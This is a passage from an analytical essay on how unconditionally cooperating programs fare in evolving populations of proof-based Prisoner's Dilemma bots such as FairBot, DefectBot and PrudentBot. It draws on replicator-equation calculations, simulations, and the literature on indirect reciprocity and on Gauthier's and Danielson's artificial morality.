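| FairBot, with no defectors | 0 | never |

If defectors are held at 1% of the population and CooperateBots and FairBots start in equal numbers, there will be one CooperateBot for every two FairBots after about 69 time units, and one for every 99 after about 460. When DefectBot replaces CooperateBot directly, the shift from equal numbers to 99 to one takes 4.6 time units. Selection by way of FairBot is a hundred times slower, but it also eliminates CooperateBot as long as the integral keeps growing. If the defectors die out quickly, the integral levels off and CooperateBot keeps whatever share it has left.

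### Where the defectors come from

DefectBot tends to die out where FairBots are common, so the argument needs a source of new defectors.

One candidate is experimentation with defection. Jiborn (2007), in *Partial Compliance*, considers the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the counterpart of FairBot is Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Where everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators can spread by neutral drift, as they can among FairBots, until there are enough of them for defectors to invade. But in a large population, Jiborn argues, a few players will always be trying out defection. Against a permanent defector, Tit for Tat loses only in the first round, while an unconditional cooperator loses in every round, so unconditional cooperators do strictly worse than Tit for Tat. Jiborn draws the odd conclusion that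 a community should punish defectors but should not suppress experiments with defection too thoroughly.

Jiborn also sees a difficulty, which is that players will experiment with unconditional cooperation too. Some combinations of selection and mutation might then produce a stable mixture, and Jiborn leaves the question to computer simulation. For the three programs here, a short calculation settles it. Suppose that in each unit of time a small fraction u of the population switches to a program picked at random from the three. DefectBot earns 3x when the average is nearly 2, so it dies out at a rate of about 2 − 3x while new copies arrive at a rate of u/3. Its share settles at about

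d = u / (3(2 − 3x))

CooperateBot's growth rate from selection is about d(1 − 2x), so its share stops changing when

x × d(1 − 2x) + u(1/3 − x) = 0

Substituting the value of d cancels u and leaves 7x² − 8x + 2 = 0. The solution that applies is x ≈ 0.37, so CooperateBot settles at about 37% of the population, however rare experiments are. When experiments are rarer, fewer new CooperateBots appear, but there are also fewer defectors to keep their numbers down, and the two effects balance.

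Unbiased mutation therefore does not remove CooperateBot. CooperateBot would die out if every experimenter switched to DefectBot, but there is no obvious reason why they all would.

Errors give FairBot an advantage over CooperateBot only if they produce defectors that FairBot can recognise in advance. Accidental wrong moves do not. A CooperateBot that defects by accident in 1% of its games has the same code as before, so a FairBot that reads the code and ignores such slips will cooperate with it and suffer the same losses as another CooperateBot would.

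### Defectors that selection cannot remove

Biologists have proposed a better source, starting from a model of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In *The Social Life of Automata*, Sigmund (1998) describes a simple version he developed with Martin Nowak. Players meet at random, and one of them can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. Indiscriminate altruists always help, defectors never do, and discriminators refuse to help anyone who failed to help in the previous round.

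Without defectors, every mixture of indiscriminate altruists and discriminators is an equilibrium, so their proportions drift. If a few defectors then appear, the outcome depends on the share of discriminators. In the version with two rounds per generation, and with help worth ten times what the helper gives up, the defectors vanish at once if discriminators make up more than 20% of the population, and take over if discriminators make up less than about 11%. In between, the defectors multiply at the expense of the indiscriminate altruists until few altruists are left, and then the discriminators eliminate the defectors. Sigmund calls this a "Pyrrhic victory". The share of indiscriminate altruists can then drift upwards again.

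*Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (Lotem, Fishman and Stone 1999), a short letter to *Nature*, introduced what biologists now call phenotypic defectors. These individuals carry a cooperative strategy but defect anyway, for example because they lack the resources to help. Selection against the strategy of defection cannot remove them, since cooperators produce new ones in every generation. Discriminators refuse to help them, while indiscriminate altruists keep helping them and get nothing back. Selection therefore acts against indiscriminate altruists, whose numbers would otherwise drift, and this can protect cooperation in the rest of the population. Sherratt and Roberts applied the idea to reciprocal altruism in 2001.

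The natural counterpart in program games is a program that defects because it runs out of proof budget or time. Suppose that 10% of the copies of both CooperateBot and FairBot are faulty in this way, that FairBots can tell which copies are faulty, and that a faulty copy's earnings still count towards the success of its design. Faulty copies of the two designs earn the same. A working CooperateBot earns 0.1 less than a working FairBot, because it loses 1 to each faulty program it meets. Since 90% of copies work, CooperateBot's overall deficit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots halves every 7.7 time units for as long as the faults continue.

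This deficit doesn't shrink when mutation becomes rarer, so it harms CooperateBot far more than the defectors that mutation supplies do. If 0.1% of the population switches to a random program in each unit of time, mutation alone leaves CooperateBot at about 37%. Adding the faulty copies brings it down to about 0.4%.

### Why altruists survive in the biological simulations

The published simulations support this view less than the arithmetic does. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 10,000 individuals in groups of 100 over 10,000 generations. Helping cost 1 and was worth 2 to the recipient. Reputations started at 0, rose to 1 after helping and fell to −1 after refusing. Individuals followed one of four strategies: help everyone, help anyone who had not just refused, help only those who had just helped, or help nobody.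 Each offspring's strategy had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random one.

With randomly assigned partners, the population cycled between cooperation and defection, and individuals helped on about 52% of occasions. Roberts then prevented a randomly chosen 10% of each generation from helping, whatever their strategy. Cooperation rose and the cycles settled down, as Lotem and colleagues would predict. But the unconditional cooperators survived, in a stable balance with the individuals who helped anyone who had not just refused.

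Mutation probably explains part of this, since it kept supplying unconditional cooperators, but the reputation rule probably matters more. In this model, an individual who refuses to help a defector gets the same bad reputation as the defector, and others may then refuse to help that individual. Unconditional cooperators waste help on defectors but never incur this penalty. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, reports the same pattern in a mathematical model where intended help sometimes fails. In that model, unconditional and conditional cooperators can coexist stably, although random shocks eventually lead the whole population to defect.

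The result changes if observers excuse a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 256 rules for judging others and found eight that can sustain cooperation. All eight excuse a player with a good reputation who refuses to help someone with a bad one. As Sigmund explains, when everyone follows one of these rules and helps accordingly, a minority of unconditional helpers cannot invade. This holds only if everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation.

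When FairBot defects against DefectBot, other FairBots don't penalize it in later games, because they respond to its code, which contains no record of past games. The standard program game therefore lacks the penalty for refusing to cooperate that helps unconditional cooperators survive in Roberts's simulation. The argument that selection removes unconditional cooperators should thus work better for programs than for the animals and people it was first meant to describe.

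### What the argument assumes

In the contest between CooperateBot and FairBot, the assumption that matters most is that the population always contains recognisable defectors. PrudentBot would not need them to outperform CooperateBot, because it exploits CooperateBot directly. The calculations also assume a very large population. With 1% defectors, FairBot's lead over CooperateBot is only 0.01 on a payoff of about 2, and chance could easily outweigh it in a small population.

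Even DefectBot's advantage over CooperateBot depends on random matching. The gap of 1 appears because both programs meet CooperateBots equally often. If CooperateBots met one another more often than they would by chance, they would receive more of the benefits they provide, and the gap would narrow or reverse.

Finally, FairBot has to read its opponents without losing payoff, as well as accurately. It searches for a proof in every meeting, including the great majority in which the opponent was going to cooperate anyway. The search saves it an average of d per meeting. With defectors at 1%, FairBot would do worse than CooperateBot if reading reduced its payoff by more than 0.01 per meeting.

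## The second view: they survive among conditional cooperators

In both views, FairBot earns d more than CooperateBot, where d is the share of defectors. In the second view, FairBots also drive defectors out. Once d is zero, both programs earn 2 in every meeting, so selection no longer favors FairBot and CooperateBot survives.

### The largest share that keeps defectors out

FairBots can protect a population only if there are enough of them. Suppose the defectors have gone, leaving a share x of CooperateBots and 1 − x of FairBots, so that everyone earns R. A lone DefectBot that arrives in this population earns T from each CooperateBot and P from each FairBot, or xT + (1 − x)P on average. It fails to spread if this is less than R, which means

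x < (R − P)/(T − P)

With the payoffs used here, the limit on the CooperateBots' share of the population is 2/3. When they make up 60%, a DefectBot earns 1.8 while everyone else earns 2, so DefectBots die out. At 70%, a DefectBot earns 2.1, so DefectBots spread.

The same limit applies to ε, the grounded FairBot's probability of cooperating unconditionally. A DefectBot earns the same whether two thirds of its opponents always cooperate or every opponent cooperates two thirds of the time.

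S does not appear in the formula. It affects how quickly CooperateBots decline once defectors are spreading, but not whether defectors can start to spread. Raising the value of cooperation to the recipient raises the limit. If cooperating gave the other player 30 instead of 3, T would be 30, R would be 29, and the limit would be 29/30, or about 97%. This change helps CooperateBots among FairBots because a defector loses more when FairBots refuse to cooperate with it. The same change did not slow CooperateBot's decline against DefectBot alone.

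### What happens above the limit

If CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population, DefectBots can spread, but only by displacing CooperateBots. Let y again be the share of FairBots. FairBot earns 2(x + y), and the population average is 2(x + y)² + 2xd. The difference, which is FairBot's growth rate, simplifies to 2yd. This is never negative, so FairBot's share never falls. As DefectBots spread, the CooperateBots they exploit become rarer, and the DefectBots then die out among the FairBots.

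It is possible to work out exactly where this ends. Let u = x/y be the number of CooperateBots per FairBot, and v = d/y the number of DefectBots per FairBot. The ratio of two programs grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, so

du/dt = −ud and dv/dt = v(x − 2y)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dv/du = −1 + 2/u, so v + u − 2 ln u stays constant. Since v is close to zero both before the defectors spread and after they have gone, u − 2 ln u must have the same value at both times. If CooperateBots start at 80%, u starts at 4 and u − 2 ln u is about 1.23. The only other u that gives this value is about 0.81, so CooperateBots end at about 45%.

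| CooperateBot's share before | DefectBot's highest share | CooperateBot's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | no growth | 60% |
| 70% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 80% | 18% | 45% |
| 90% | 65% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99% | practically none |

FairBots make up the rest of the population afterwards. A small excess over the limit reduces CooperateBot's share only slightly, but a large one reduces it almost to zero.

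This is a more extreme form of the "Pyrrhic victory" that Sigmund described. In his model, defectors take over permanently if there are too few discriminators, but in the replicator equation for these three programs, FairBots recover from any share above zero. Sigmund's discriminators help everyone in the first round, including defectors, while FairBot reads its opponent before its first move and never loses anything to a DefectBot.

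Sigmund adds that defectors who try to invade too often will never succeed. The same holds here, because each failed invasion also reduces the CooperateBots' share of the population. If DefectBots appear at 1% in a population otherwise split equally between CooperateBots and FairBots, they die out, but CooperateBots end up at 49.5%. Frequent small invasions can therefore keep CooperateBots below the limit, and a large invasion is possible only after a long quiet period.

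### A thousand simulated populations

The outcome is harder to predict by hand with more than three programs, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs. Six have already appeared: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot with a limited budget, CupodBot, OBot and EBot. The other two are TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent's code against CooperateBot and copies the resulting move, and DBot, which runs its opponent's code against DefectBot and plays the opposite move.

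Before running simulations, they proved in Lean what each pair of programs plays when the proof budget is large. The outcomes for two pairs, FairBot with DBot and FairBot with EBot, depend on the open problem about proof lengths that also affected CupodTrollBot. Again, the default assumption is that the critical proof does not fit within the budget.

They then drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible mixture of the eight programs equally likely, and followed each with the replicator equation for at least 100,000 units of time. In all 1,000, the programs that remained always cooperated with one another, and each earned 2.

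| Programs remaining | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, FairBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| FairBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| FairBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and FairBot | 7 |

CooperateBot was therefore still present in 962 populations. FairBot was present in all of them, with a final share between 15% and 100%.

The limit of two thirds reappears in the study's list of equilibria. One extreme case is two thirds CooperateBots and one third FairBots. Another is two thirds CooperateBots, two ninths TitForTatBots and one ninth FairBots. TitForTatBots can replace some of the FairBots because they also defect against DefectBot, but they can't replace all of them because OBot exploits TitForTatBot. OBot earns 2 from each CooperateBot and 3 from each TitForTatBot, so with CooperateBots at two thirds, it would average more than 2 if TitForTatBots exceeded two ninths. At least one ninth of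 the population must therefore be FairBots, and the study finds that no fully cooperative equilibrium has fewer.

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with three other sets of programs. All the populations again reached full cooperation in the sets of seven and twelve programs, but only 97.5% did so in a set of ten that included DupocTrollBot and CupodTrollBot. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot and defects against FairBot, so it benefits defectors but not FairBot. In that set, 23 populations were still at full defection after a billion units of time.

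### What "present" means, and who was missing

The figure of 962 is weaker evidence for CooperateBot than it looks, because the study counts a program as present if its share is at least one in a million. A CooperateBot at 0.0001% counts as much as one at 60%. In a population of 1,000, that minimum share would be a thousandth of a program.

The simulation also leaves out mutation and chance, so programs with equal payoffs keep the same shares forever, and mutation adds no new copies of a program that has nearly died out. The equation still tests the final mixtures against DefectBot, because it never reduces DefectBot's share to exactly zero. If a population had settled with more than two thirds CooperateBots, the few remaining DefectBots would have started to spread again.

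A more serious limit concerns programs that cooperate with one another but exploit CooperateBot. The eight programs did not include PrudentBot, but they did include EBot, which similarly cooperates with its own copies and defects against CooperateBot. EBot failed to spread partly because, under the study's default assumption, FairBot cannot verify within its budget that EBot will cooperate, so it defects and exploits EBot.

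If the critical proof does fit, FairBot and EBot cooperate. EBot then earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 2 from each FairBot, for an average of 2 + x, so it can invade any mixture of only CooperateBots and FairBots. The two-thirds limit no longer applies. TitForTatBot can still stop EBot, since it defects against EBot because EBot defects against CooperateBot. EBot loses 1 in each of these meetings, so it cannot invade as long as there is at least one TitForTatBot for every three CooperateBots. On this assumption about proof lengths, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection after a billion units of time.

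PrudentBot with a limited budget raises the same problem. Duclaux and colleagues worked out its moves both when the critical proofs fit in the budget and when they do not, and found that it exploits CooperateBot in both cases. If the proofs do not fit, PrudentBot defects against FairBot and against its own copies. In a mixture of CooperateBots and FairBots, it then earns exactly what DefectBot earns, and the limit of two thirds holds. If the proofs do fit, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and can invade whenever there are CooperateBots to exploit. Whether CooperateBot survives in these populations therefore depends partly on an unsolved problem in logic.

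### Drift past the limit

Even without such programs, CooperateBot's share can change once the defectors have gone. This is an objection to the second view, which rests on the claim that nothing removes CooperateBot at that point.

Suppose each new generation in a population of N programs consists of copies of randomly chosen members of the last. If 50 out of 100 programs are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, the next generation may have 46 CooperateBots or 54. Both programs earn the same payoff, so the expected number stays at 50, but the actual number changes randomly from one generation to the next.

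Suppose that a single CooperateBot appears among FairBots, and let p be the probability that its descendants reach two thirds of the population before they die out. Since the expected number of CooperateBots never changes, it must still be 1 when one of these two things has happened. At that point the number is 2N/3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

p × 2N/3 = 1, which gives p = 3/(2N)

For a single newcomer, this probability is 1.5% when N = 100 and 0.15% when N = 1,000. It is much higher when CooperateBot is already common. Starting from a share x below the limit, the probability is 3x/2, so a population with 40% CooperateBots has a 60% chance of drifting to the limit before losing them all.

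In a larger population, each newcomer is less likely to start a lineage that reaches the limit, but there are also more newcomers. If a fraction μ of each generation mutates into CooperateBots, there are Nμ newcomers per generation. As long as they are rare enough not to overlap, lineages that reach the limit start at a rate of Nμ × 3/(2N) = 1.5μ per generation, whatever the size of the population.

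Drift does take longer in a larger population. In this model, a successful lineage needs about 0.9N generations on average to reach two thirds, which is 90 generations in a population of 100 and 90,000 in a population of 100,000. Any defectors that appear during that time will push the CooperateBots back, so a large population is safer if new defectors turn up regularly.

Once the share of CooperateBots passes the limit, the next DefectBot has an advantage and will probably spread. In the replicator equation FairBots always recover, but a small population may have too few left to do so. Suppose 99 of 100 programs are CooperateBots and one is a FairBot. After DefectBots have replaced the CooperateBots, the FairBot has no copy to cooperate with, so it earns 0 like everyone else and may disappear by chance. The population then stays at full defection until new FairBots arise and meet each other.

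Drift also makes the coexistence of CooperateBot and FairBot temporary, even if no defector ever appears. Without mutation, a finite population that starts with a share x of CooperateBots will eventually either consist entirely of them, with probability x, or lose them all, with probability 1 − x. The second view is right that selection does not remove CooperateBot from such a population, but chance may remove it or make it common enough for defectors to return.

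### The same problem in repeated games

Game theorists found this weakness in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma long before anyone simulated FairBots. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it outperforms every mutant that appears in small enough numbers. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no deterministic strategy meets this standard against mixtures of mutants. Tit for Tat, for example, cannot outperform a strategy that always cooperates, because in a population of only those two, everyone cooperates in every round.

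A strategy may still be neutrally stable, which means that no rare mutant does better than it. But a mutant that does equally well can drift into the population and give a second mutant an advantage, as van Veelen points out in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*. This is called indirect invasion. García and van Veelen (2018) use Tit for Tat as their example in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Permanent defectors cannot invade a population of Tit for Tat players directly, but they can after enough unconditional cooperators have drifted in.

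In *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), García and van Veelen proved that every equilibrium of the repeated game has such a path out if further rounds are likely enough. Some of these paths lead from defection back to cooperation. A suspicious version of Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent, can enter a population of permanent defectors because both strategies defect in every round there. Once it is common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent can invade.

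García and van Veelen simulated populations of strategies with no limit on their complexity. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, strategies more often spread by chance despite selection against them. García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies cannot escape the cycles, and that the way new strategies arise has more influence on the level of cooperation.

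Recent simulations support the last point. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that mutation promotes cooperation in the repeated game. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended this to populations of up to 100,000, with strategies that remember one or two rounds. When cooperation broke down, it was usually because drift had made reciprocators too lenient. Populations of 1,000 under strong selection spent more time defecting than cooperating when mutation rates were below 0.01%, but cooperated nearly all the time when rates were between 0.5% and 5%.

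Nowak explains that in a large population, frequent mutation maintains a diverse community of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. But in a population of 100, more mutation made cooperative periods shorter. García and van Veelen's examples of cycling populations used a mutation rate of 0.01%, so their results need not conflict with Nowak's. The two sets of strategies also differ.

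The earlier calculation for CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot is consistent with this. With mutation to a random program, CooperateBot settled at about 37%, well below the limit of two thirds. That calculation assumed a population too large for drift to matter. In a finite population, frequent mutation would keep pulling CooperateBot's share back towards 37%, while rare mutation would let it drift.

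### Programs that block the drift

The theorem about repeated games does not hold for program games in general. Players in a repeated game see only each other's moves, so they cannot distinguish two strategies that have behaved identically so far, but programs can compare code. In a population of CliqueBots, a mutant with any other text earns less than they do, so no mutant can spread by neutral drift and make it possible for another to invade. CliqueBot is therefore evolutionarily stable, but only because it defects against every cooperator whose text differs from its own, including CooperateBot.

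FairBot lacks this protection because it cooperates with CooperateBot. Tit for Tat has the same weakness in the repeated game, but players' mistakes can remove this weakness there. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable if mistakes are always possible and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. Mistakes help because they lead strategies that would otherwise behave identically to act differently. They do not help FairBot because it reads only its opponent's code.

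Sigmund's example of a strategy that benefits from mistakes is Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. If a Pavlov player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns T and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot drift into a Pavlov population, which leaves defectors without easy targets there. Pavlov can also resist defectors directly if 2R exceeds T + P, according to Sigmund, and the payoffs used here meet that condition. Like PrudentBot, Pavlov cooperates with its own kind and exploits anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

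## The third view: other cooperators will exploit them, and perhaps should

A program that reads its opponent's code can deliberately exploit an unconditional cooperator at the first meeting, whereas Pavlov does so only after an accidental defection. Such a program can cooperate with FairBots and its own copies while defecting against every CooperateBot for a payoff of 3. If these programs are present, CooperateBot can be exploited even after the last defector has gone. About two decades before anyone built PrudentBot, philosophers were arguing about whether such a program deserves to be called moral.

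### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest gives people a reason to be moral. Esmaeili's *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) connects Gauthier's argument to Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Gauthier compares a straightforward maximizer with a constrained maximizer. The straightforward maximizer makes whichever move gives her the higher payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always defection. The constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

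The argument depends on people being able to see what kind of person they are dealing with. Gauthier calls someone whose intentions are completely visible "transparent", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nobody thinks humans are, though we may be "translucent". Among transparent players, a constrained maximizer earns 2 with another constrained maximizer and 0 with a straightforward maximizer, while a straightforward maximizer earns 0 with either. A player choosing between the two characters should therefore choose to be a constrained maximizer.

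Constrained maximizers treat an unconditional cooperator as FairBot does. They expect cooperation, so they cooperate, and both sides earn 2.

### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson turned these characters into Prolog programs that could read and run one another. This forced him to deal with a circularity in Gauthier's rule. If two constrained maximizers each cooperate only when the other will, the rule alone doesn't determine what either does. Danielson wrote a program that approximates the rule and cooperates with its own copies.

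Danielson also wrote a rival to the constrained maximizer, the reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in return for cooperation and defect in return for defection. An unconditional cooperator fails this test because it would cooperate either way, so the reciprocal cooperator defects against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two programs do equally well against themselves, each other and a permanent defector. But against an unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal cooperator gets T and the constrained maximizer gets only R.

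Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains the difference using the example of two merchants. One always sells at a fair price, while the other does so only for customers who bargain and overcharges the rest.

Danielson argues that restraint should benefit the player who shows it. A player who cooperates with a constrained maximizer gives up a chance at 3, but gets 2 instead of the 0 that defecting would have brought. Cooperating with an unconditional cooperator means giving up the same chance for no benefit, since the unconditional cooperator would have cooperated anyway.

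Philipps noticed that Gauthier's rule responds to the other player's move, whereas Danielson's responds to the other player's rule, a difference that Gauthier and Danielson had largely overlooked. No rule about moves alone can reproduce Danielson's. There are four possible rules about moves, 16 rules about those rules, and 65,536 at the next level up. One of the 65,536 defects against Danielson's reciprocal cooperator and cooperates with everyone else, so a player who exploits altruists may meet another player who defects against them.

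Philipps also found that two reciprocal cooperators reach a stalemate when they meet. Each cooperates only with an opponent whose cooperation depends on its own, and neither can safely commit first, because the other would exploit it. He suggested that two players following the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't settle what they do. Danielson had already proposed a similar but more restricted default.

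Ten years later, in *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) studied how many kinds of reciprocal cooperator fare when they compete. The study built on the economist David Levine's suggestion that how much people care about others' payoffs depends on how altruistic those others seem. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that a wide range of such preferences can survive evolution, and conjectured that fewer would survive in competition with one another. Danielson tested this conjecture with evolutionary simulations of individual agents, in several games and with differing preferences.

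Reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best level of cooperation. The agents raced to the "moral high ground", went through unstable cycles of changing preferences and, once they had mechanisms for reciprocating, formed hierarchies in which some cooperators exploited others. Danielson expected cooperation built on reciprocity to be complex, less than optimal and hard to change.

This is good evidence that cooperators compete with each other, but weaker evidence that the type that exploits altruists wins, because the outcomes also include cycles and races for the high ground. An encyclopedia entry on the field, also titled *Artificial Morality*, similarly reports a common finding that simulations tend to raise the importance of reciprocity and fairness at the expense of altruism.

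### PrudentBot's two proofs

PrudentBot gets much the same result as the reciprocal cooperator, but it uses Löb's theorem instead of a default rule. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues proved that even a better-designed program could not do without the proof about DefectBot, at least if it decides entirely by what is provable about its opponents' behaviour. Suppose a program checks only how the opponent will treat it, and Peano Arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will find that proof and cooperate, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this as well. FairBot and CooperateBot then both provably cooperate with the program, and it has no other information to tell them apart, so it has to cooperate with both. To exploit altruists without losing FairBot's cooperation, a program has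 to check how its opponent treats a third program, which is close to what Philipps found about rules.

PrudentBot searches for a proof about DefectBot in a stronger system, which adds to Peano Arithmetic the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. But the Löb argument for two PrudentBots runs in ordinary Peano Arithmetic, so it seems to rely on a fact that Peano Arithmetic can't establish.

PrudentBot's code checks whether the stronger system contains a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Such a proof is a finite text that can be checked line by line, so Peano Arithmetic can prove that it exists without accepting the extra axiom. That leaves only the other condition, so PrudentBot cooperates with its copy exactly when there is a proof that the copy cooperates. As with FairBot, Löb's theorem then shows that the two copies cooperate.

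| Opponent | Proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Proof that it defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's move | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | D | 3 |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | D | 0 |
| CliqueBot | No | Yes | D | 0 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | C | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | C | 2 |

The strength of the second system also matters for other opponents. Consider a FairBot that runs its own search in the stronger system. Like an ordinary FairBot, it defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of the stronger system, which that system can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the two earn 0 from each other. Moving PrudentBot's second search up one more level fixes this case. Barasz and colleagues point out that a much stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs at no added risk, because the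 proof that the opponent cooperates still has to come from Peano Arithmetic.

### An altruist that passes the test

PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats one particular program, and an unconditional cooperator needs very little modification to pass.

```
ExceptionBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to DefectBot's:
        return D
    return C
```

PrudentBot can easily prove that ExceptionBot cooperates with it, since PrudentBot's code differs from DefectBot's, and that ExceptionBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates and earns 2, although it could have earned 3 by defecting. A DefectBot with one extra space in its code would exploit ExceptionBot.

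Danielson's rule, applied exactly, would exploit ExceptionBot, because ExceptionBot's cooperation doesn't depend on what the other player does. PrudentBot only approximates that rule. The approximation works against CooperateBot, but it would work less well if programmers who write altruists knew that PrudentBots were common and added the extra line. PrudentBot's programmer could respond by testing opponents against several defectors, and the altruists' programmers could respond to that. The results below are for an unmodified CooperateBot.

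### What PrudentBot does to a population

Let c, f, p and d be the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot. With random meetings and the usual payoffs, they earn on average

CooperateBot: 2(c + f) − p − d

FairBot: 2(c + f + p)

PrudentBot: 3c + 2(f + p)

DefectBot: 3c

PrudentBot earns c more than FairBot because it takes an extra 1 from each CooperateBot and otherwise earns the same. If proof searches reduce a bot's payoff, PrudentBot's lead is smaller than c because it runs a second search. FairBot earns d + 3p more than CooperateBot. A PrudentBot adds three times as much to that gap as a DefectBot does, because CooperateBot loses 1 to either of them, while FairBot earns 2 from a PrudentBot and nothing from a DefectBot.

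In a population of 40% CooperateBots, 50% FairBots and 10% PrudentBots, with no defectors, CooperateBot earns 1.7, FairBot 2.0 and PrudentBot 2.4. The average is 1.92. If we treat the growth rates as constant over one unit of time, the shares change as follows.

| Program | Share before | Payoff | Growth rate | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 40% | 1.7 | −0.22 | 31.2% |
| FairBot | 50% | 2.0 | +0.08 | 54.0% |
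| PrudentBot | 10% | 2.4 | +0.48 | 14.8% |

FairBot grows too, because it earns 2 from everyone here, while every meeting between a PrudentBot and a CooperateBot pulls the population average below 2.

We can calculate the final state exactly. Without defectors, the average payoff is 2 − 2cp, so FairBot's share grows at a rate of 2cp. CooperateBot's growth rate is −p(3 − 2c), so 3 − 2c also grows at a rate of 2cp. The ratio f/(3 − 2c) therefore stays at its starting value, 0.5/2.2. Once the CooperateBots are gone, c = 0 and the ratio equals f/3, so FairBots end at 68% and PrudentBots at 32%.

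PrudentBot therefore replaces CooperateBot but not FairBot. Its lead over FairBot is c, which falls to zero as PrudentBot spreads, and the two then earn the same. Danielson's view that the less tolerant program is better holds only while there are altruists to exploit.

CooperateBot can't come back while PrudentBots remain. A rare CooperateBot in a population of FairBots and PrudentBots earns 2 − 3p, where p is the share of PrudentBots, while the other programs earn 2. With PrudentBots at 32%, CooperateBot earns about 1.05, and its share of the population halves roughly every 0.7 time units. Even a 1% share of PrudentBots stops CooperateBot from growing.

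Mutation sustains far fewer CooperateBots if experimenters can also switch to PrudentBot. CooperateBot settled at about 37% without that option, but now PrudentBots settle at about 57%. New CooperateBots arrive at a rate of u/4, where u is again the fraction of the population that experiments, and existing ones decline at a rate of about 3 × 0.57, so their share settles at roughly 0.15u, or 0.015% if u is 0.1%.

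In a finite population without mutation, though, PrudentBots can disappear by chance, because they do no better than FairBots once there are no CooperateBots left to exploit. If they start at 32% of the population, they have a 68% chance of eventually dying out. CooperateBots could then drift back in among the FairBots, until a new PrudentBot appeared and exploited them.

### Do tolerated altruists feed defectors?

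Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson devoted a chapter to the charge, with a question mark in the title. According to Philipps, Danielson could have retreated to saying that his claim was only about rationality, but he chose to argue about morality as well.

He compares the societies that each rule produces. Constrained maximizers support unconditional cooperators, so they indirectly support the straightforward maximizers who live off unconditional cooperators. Reciprocal cooperators push out both the unconditional cooperators and the straightforward maximizers. Philipps compares this to Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will have nothing to eat.

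In the replicator equation, DefectBot earns 3c, all of it from CooperateBots, so Danielson is right that defectors depend on unconditional cooperators. But among FairBots, defectors can spread only if CooperateBots exceed two thirds of the population. Below that limit, eliminating CooperateBots protects the population only against a later rise in their numbers.

Exploiting altruists also lowers the total payoff. When PrudentBot meets CooperateBot, they get 3 − 1 = 2 points in total, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them 4. We can compare PrudentBot with DefectBot by letting each invade a population of CooperateBots and FairBots from a tiny initial share, and adding up how far the average payoff falls below 2 over the whole invasion. If FairBot's share goes from y₀ to y₁, the total shortfall for PrudentBot is ln(y₁/y₀), because the shortfall at each moment is 2cp, which is also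 FairBot's growth rate. For DefectBot, the total is 1/y₀ − 1/y₁ + ln(y₁/y₀).

| CooperateBot's share before | Points lost per program if PrudentBot invades | Points lost per program if DefectBot invades |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | practically none |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 11.1 |

A fully cooperative population earns 2 points per program in each unit of time, so even in the worst case shown, a PrudentBot invasion loses it less than it would earn in half a time unit. At 80% or 90%, that is a small loss in exchange for protection against DefectBots. At 60%, the population gains nothing for the loss, unless CooperateBots would otherwise have drifted past the limit. So I think Danielson's argument is good for populations with a great many altruists but poor for those with a moderate number.

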